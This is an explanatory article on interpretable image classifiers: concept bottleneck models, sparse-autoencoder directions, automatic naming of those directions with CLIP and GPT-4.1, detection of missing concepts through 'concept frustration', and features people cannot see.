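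With a linear label predictor, the model could achieve accuracy or independence on this task, but not both. A linear predictor can't compute the right class from the digits alone, just as it can't detect when an animal has exactly one of two markings. The side channel then supplies combinations of concepts, such as "the first marking but not the second". Heavy use of a side channel can therefore mean that the label predictor is too simple, rather than that a concept is missing.

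On CelebA, the penalty lowered a linear model's accuracy on the attribute "young" only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The largest weights had often been on unnamed numbers, but with the penalty they moved to concepts such as "gray hair".

The SIS doesn't measure whether the "gray hair" score still represents grey hair. Debot and Marra assume that other measures keep the concept scores free of leakage. If a penalty closes the side channel but joint training still rewards class information in the concept scores, the remainder may move into those scores.

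### Taking the directions from the network

The other approach makes it easy to cover the features, because it starts from the features themselves. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the feature vector z from a list h in which most numbers are zero. In the version used by De Santis and colleagues,

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(z − b) + b_E) and ẑ = W_Dᵀ h + b

Training minimises the squared distance between ẑ and z plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of h. Each row of W_D is a direction, and the matching entry of h measures how much of that direction a picture contains. The penalty encourages the autoencoder to describe each picture with few directions, in the hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing. On ImageNet, the autoencoder had 8,192 directions and used an average of 39 per picture. On the bird images, it had 512 and used about eight.

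The autoencoder leaves a remainder of its own, z − ẑ. Besides accuracy, De Santis and colleagues checked how much of the network's performance survives with

1 − (L(ẑ) − L(z)) / (L(0) − L(z))

where L is the classification loss and L(0) is the loss with all features set to zero. After they removed rarely used directions, this was 97.6% on ImageNet, 99.4% on skin lesions and 89.4% on birds. The rebuilt bird features kept nearly all of the original accuracy, so they usually led to the right species but probably with less confidence. Features set to zero are also an easy baseline to beat, which makes all these percentages look high.

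In 2024, Rao and colleagues used such directions as the concept layer of a CBM for CLIP. Their method, Discover-then-Name, gives each direction the name whose text vector lies closest to it. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) lists the method's accuracy with CLIP ResNet-50 features as 67.5% on CIFAR-100 and 68.4% on CUB, compared with 70.1% and 72.1% for a linear probe. But when De Santis and colleagues allowed only five contributing concepts per prediction, the method reached 38.2% on CUB, so five concepts were not enough to identify most of the birds, even if the names are accurate.

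Pictures and words occupy different parts of CLIP's vector space, as Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) point out in *SCoCCA*. The two kinds of vector follow different distributions, and a flat boundary can separate them. Choosing the nearest word as the name for an image direction assumes no such separation. That word may therefore be far from the direction, and may be the nearest for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

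Gordon and colleagues reduce this gap by finding the directions along which matching pictures and captions are most strongly correlated. They then give each direction a different name from a list of ImageNet classes, choosing the assignment with the highest total similarity. A direction gets a name even if nothing on the list fits it.

### Are the names right?

De Santis and colleagues treat a name as a hypothesis. They show GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate a direction, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second group look similar to the first, which should help the model identify what is distinctive about the first group. The model then generates a short name.

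Because the name given to an autoencoder direction may be wrong, the final model replaces these directions with the concept layer trained on GPT-4.1's labels. The new scores are more likely to match their names, but they are less closely tied to the original network. The new "yellow belly" direction may differ from the one the original network used, so the final model is a separate classifier rather than an explanation of the original.

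GPT-4.1 sees the 25 pictures that activate the direction most as well as the name, so its labels may reflect something the pictures have in common that the name misses. De Santis and colleagues tested the effect of example pictures on 293 human-labelled bird attributes, with 25 pictures for each. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time from the name alone and 69.5% with example pictures. Showing it one bird at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but doing this for ImageNet would have increased the cost from $370 to $9,250.

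Noisy human labels limit how high these figures can go, but they are still low. Most birds lack most attributes, so if the pictures were a random sample, always answering "absent" might have agreed with the labels more often.

Some names were clearly doubtful. The skin-lesion model associated ordinary moles with terms for skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the highlighting marked the skin around the mole and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it. They write that there is still no systematic way to check whether a concept layer has learned a concept as intended.

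Gong and colleagues name directions in CLIP and then return to CLIP's text vectors. One language model describes the pictures that activate a direction most strongly, and another summarises the descriptions and scores the resulting names. It favours names that are visible, help distinguish the classes and don't describe shortcuts such as the background. An algorithm then adds names one at a time, each time choosing the one whose text vector most improves the reconstruction of the picture vectors. For a new picture with vector z, they find a few weights wⱼ such that

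z = w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ + ε

where cⱼ is the text vector of name j. They discard the remainder ε and classify the rest with a linear layer.

This lost almost no accuracy, averaging 86.97% over 11 datasets against 87.38% for a linear probe. CLIP can also classify without training examples, by comparing a picture with the class names, and the rebuilt vectors did as well at this as the originals (69.73% against 69.69%). The discarded remainder therefore mattered little for telling these classes apart.

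The method selects names for how well their vectors rebuild the features, so its success is mainly geometric. Removing the names for backgrounds doesn't remove the backgrounds from the image vectors. When the algorithm rebuilds a vector from the remaining names, their weights can still encode part of the background.

Thirty-nine volunteers rated the explanations for pictures from five of the datasets on whether the concepts were visible, described the picture and had a causal link to the class. They preferred this method to the alternatives. But some of the examples Gong and colleagues publish are odd. The top concepts for a Tibetan terrier include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", and those for a bassoon include "a long-handled tool". "An animal with a black-tipped tail" helps identify both the terrier and a cock.

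A stricter test would be to give people only the name and ask them to predict which new pictures score high on the direction. If they can't, the name doesn't describe the direction, even if it seems plausible when shown with a picture.

### Noticing that a concept is missing

A missing concept can also distort the relations between the named ones. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But going underground brings the traveller closer to both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

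They also derive how accurate a classifier can be if it knows only some of the concepts. In their model, all concepts have normal distributions, and the class depends on whether a weighted sum of them plus noise is positive. The best possible accuracy is

½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

T₁ is the signal in the known concepts, and T₃ is the part of the unknown signal that the known concepts predict. T₂ measures whether these two signals reinforce or oppose each other. T₄ is the part of the unknown signal that the known concepts can't predict, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

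Suppose there is one known and one unknown concept, both with weight 1, and no noise. The known concept has variance 1 and covariance ρ with the unknown one, and the unpredictable part of the unknown concept also has variance 1. Then T₁ = 1, T₂ = ρ, T₃ = ρ² and T₄ = 1. The best accuracy is 75% for ρ = 0, 81% for ρ = 0.5 and 65% for ρ = −0.5. A missing concept therefore lowers the best accuracy more when its contribution is negatively correlated with that of the known concepts.

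To detect such conflicts, Parisini and colleagues compare two named directions with each direction from a sparse autoencoder. They measure similarity only in ways that matter for the class, using the matrix

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

over pictures near the decision boundary, where p is the predicted probability and g is the direction in which the class score rises fastest. Three directions are "frustrated" if the sign of the similarity between the two named ones differs from the product of the signs of their similarities to the third.

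This measure can't work on a linear classifier with two classes, because g is the same for every picture. The similarity of directions u and v therefore has the sign of (u · g)(v · g). For a third direction d, the product of its similarities to u and v has the sign of (u · g)(v · g)(d · g)², which is the same sign. Parisini and colleagues avoid this by training a small non-linear network on the features, so any frustration they find depends on that network as well as on the features.

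Their vision test used CLIP features to tell gulls from terns. The named concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. Adding the missing concept lowered the frustration between the other two, but the drop was barely significant (p = 0.0488 over ten overlapping training sets). They had also chosen the three concepts because the correlations among them conflicted. This is weak evidence that the method could find a concept nobody had thought of, and someone would still have to name that concept.

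### Missing words and patterns people cannot see

Some directions have no name because nobody has needed a word for them. In *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions to study DINOv2, an image model from Meta. They found that different tasks use different directions. Outlining objects relies on directions for boundaries, while classification uses some that respond everywhere in a picture except on the object. No everyday word describes that pattern, but a sentence can. An automatic naming method that uses only the highlighted regions might mislabel such a direction, for example as "grass" if the picture shows a rabbit on a lawn.

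People can also learn new concepts. De Santis and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Teaching can therefore fill gaps in the concept list where words are missing.

Other features may be beyond human perception. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network mistook each one for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that wrong class. A picture that clearly showed a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The changes must have contained patterns that help to recognise real cats, even though people can't see them.

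In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues later found that these patterns are much less useful to networks trained without class labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. The patterns may therefore matter less in models such as DINOv2 than in the classifiers Ilyas and colleagues studied, although models trained in other ways could have different invisible features.

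Automatic naming wouldn't reveal such a feature. If a direction responds to an invisible pattern that is common in photographs of cats, the pictures that activate it most will show cats. A language model will probably suggest "whiskers" or "pointed ears", and the name will agree with the scores on most ordinary photographs. To expose the mistake, researchers would have to change the pattern and the ears separately and see which change affects the score.
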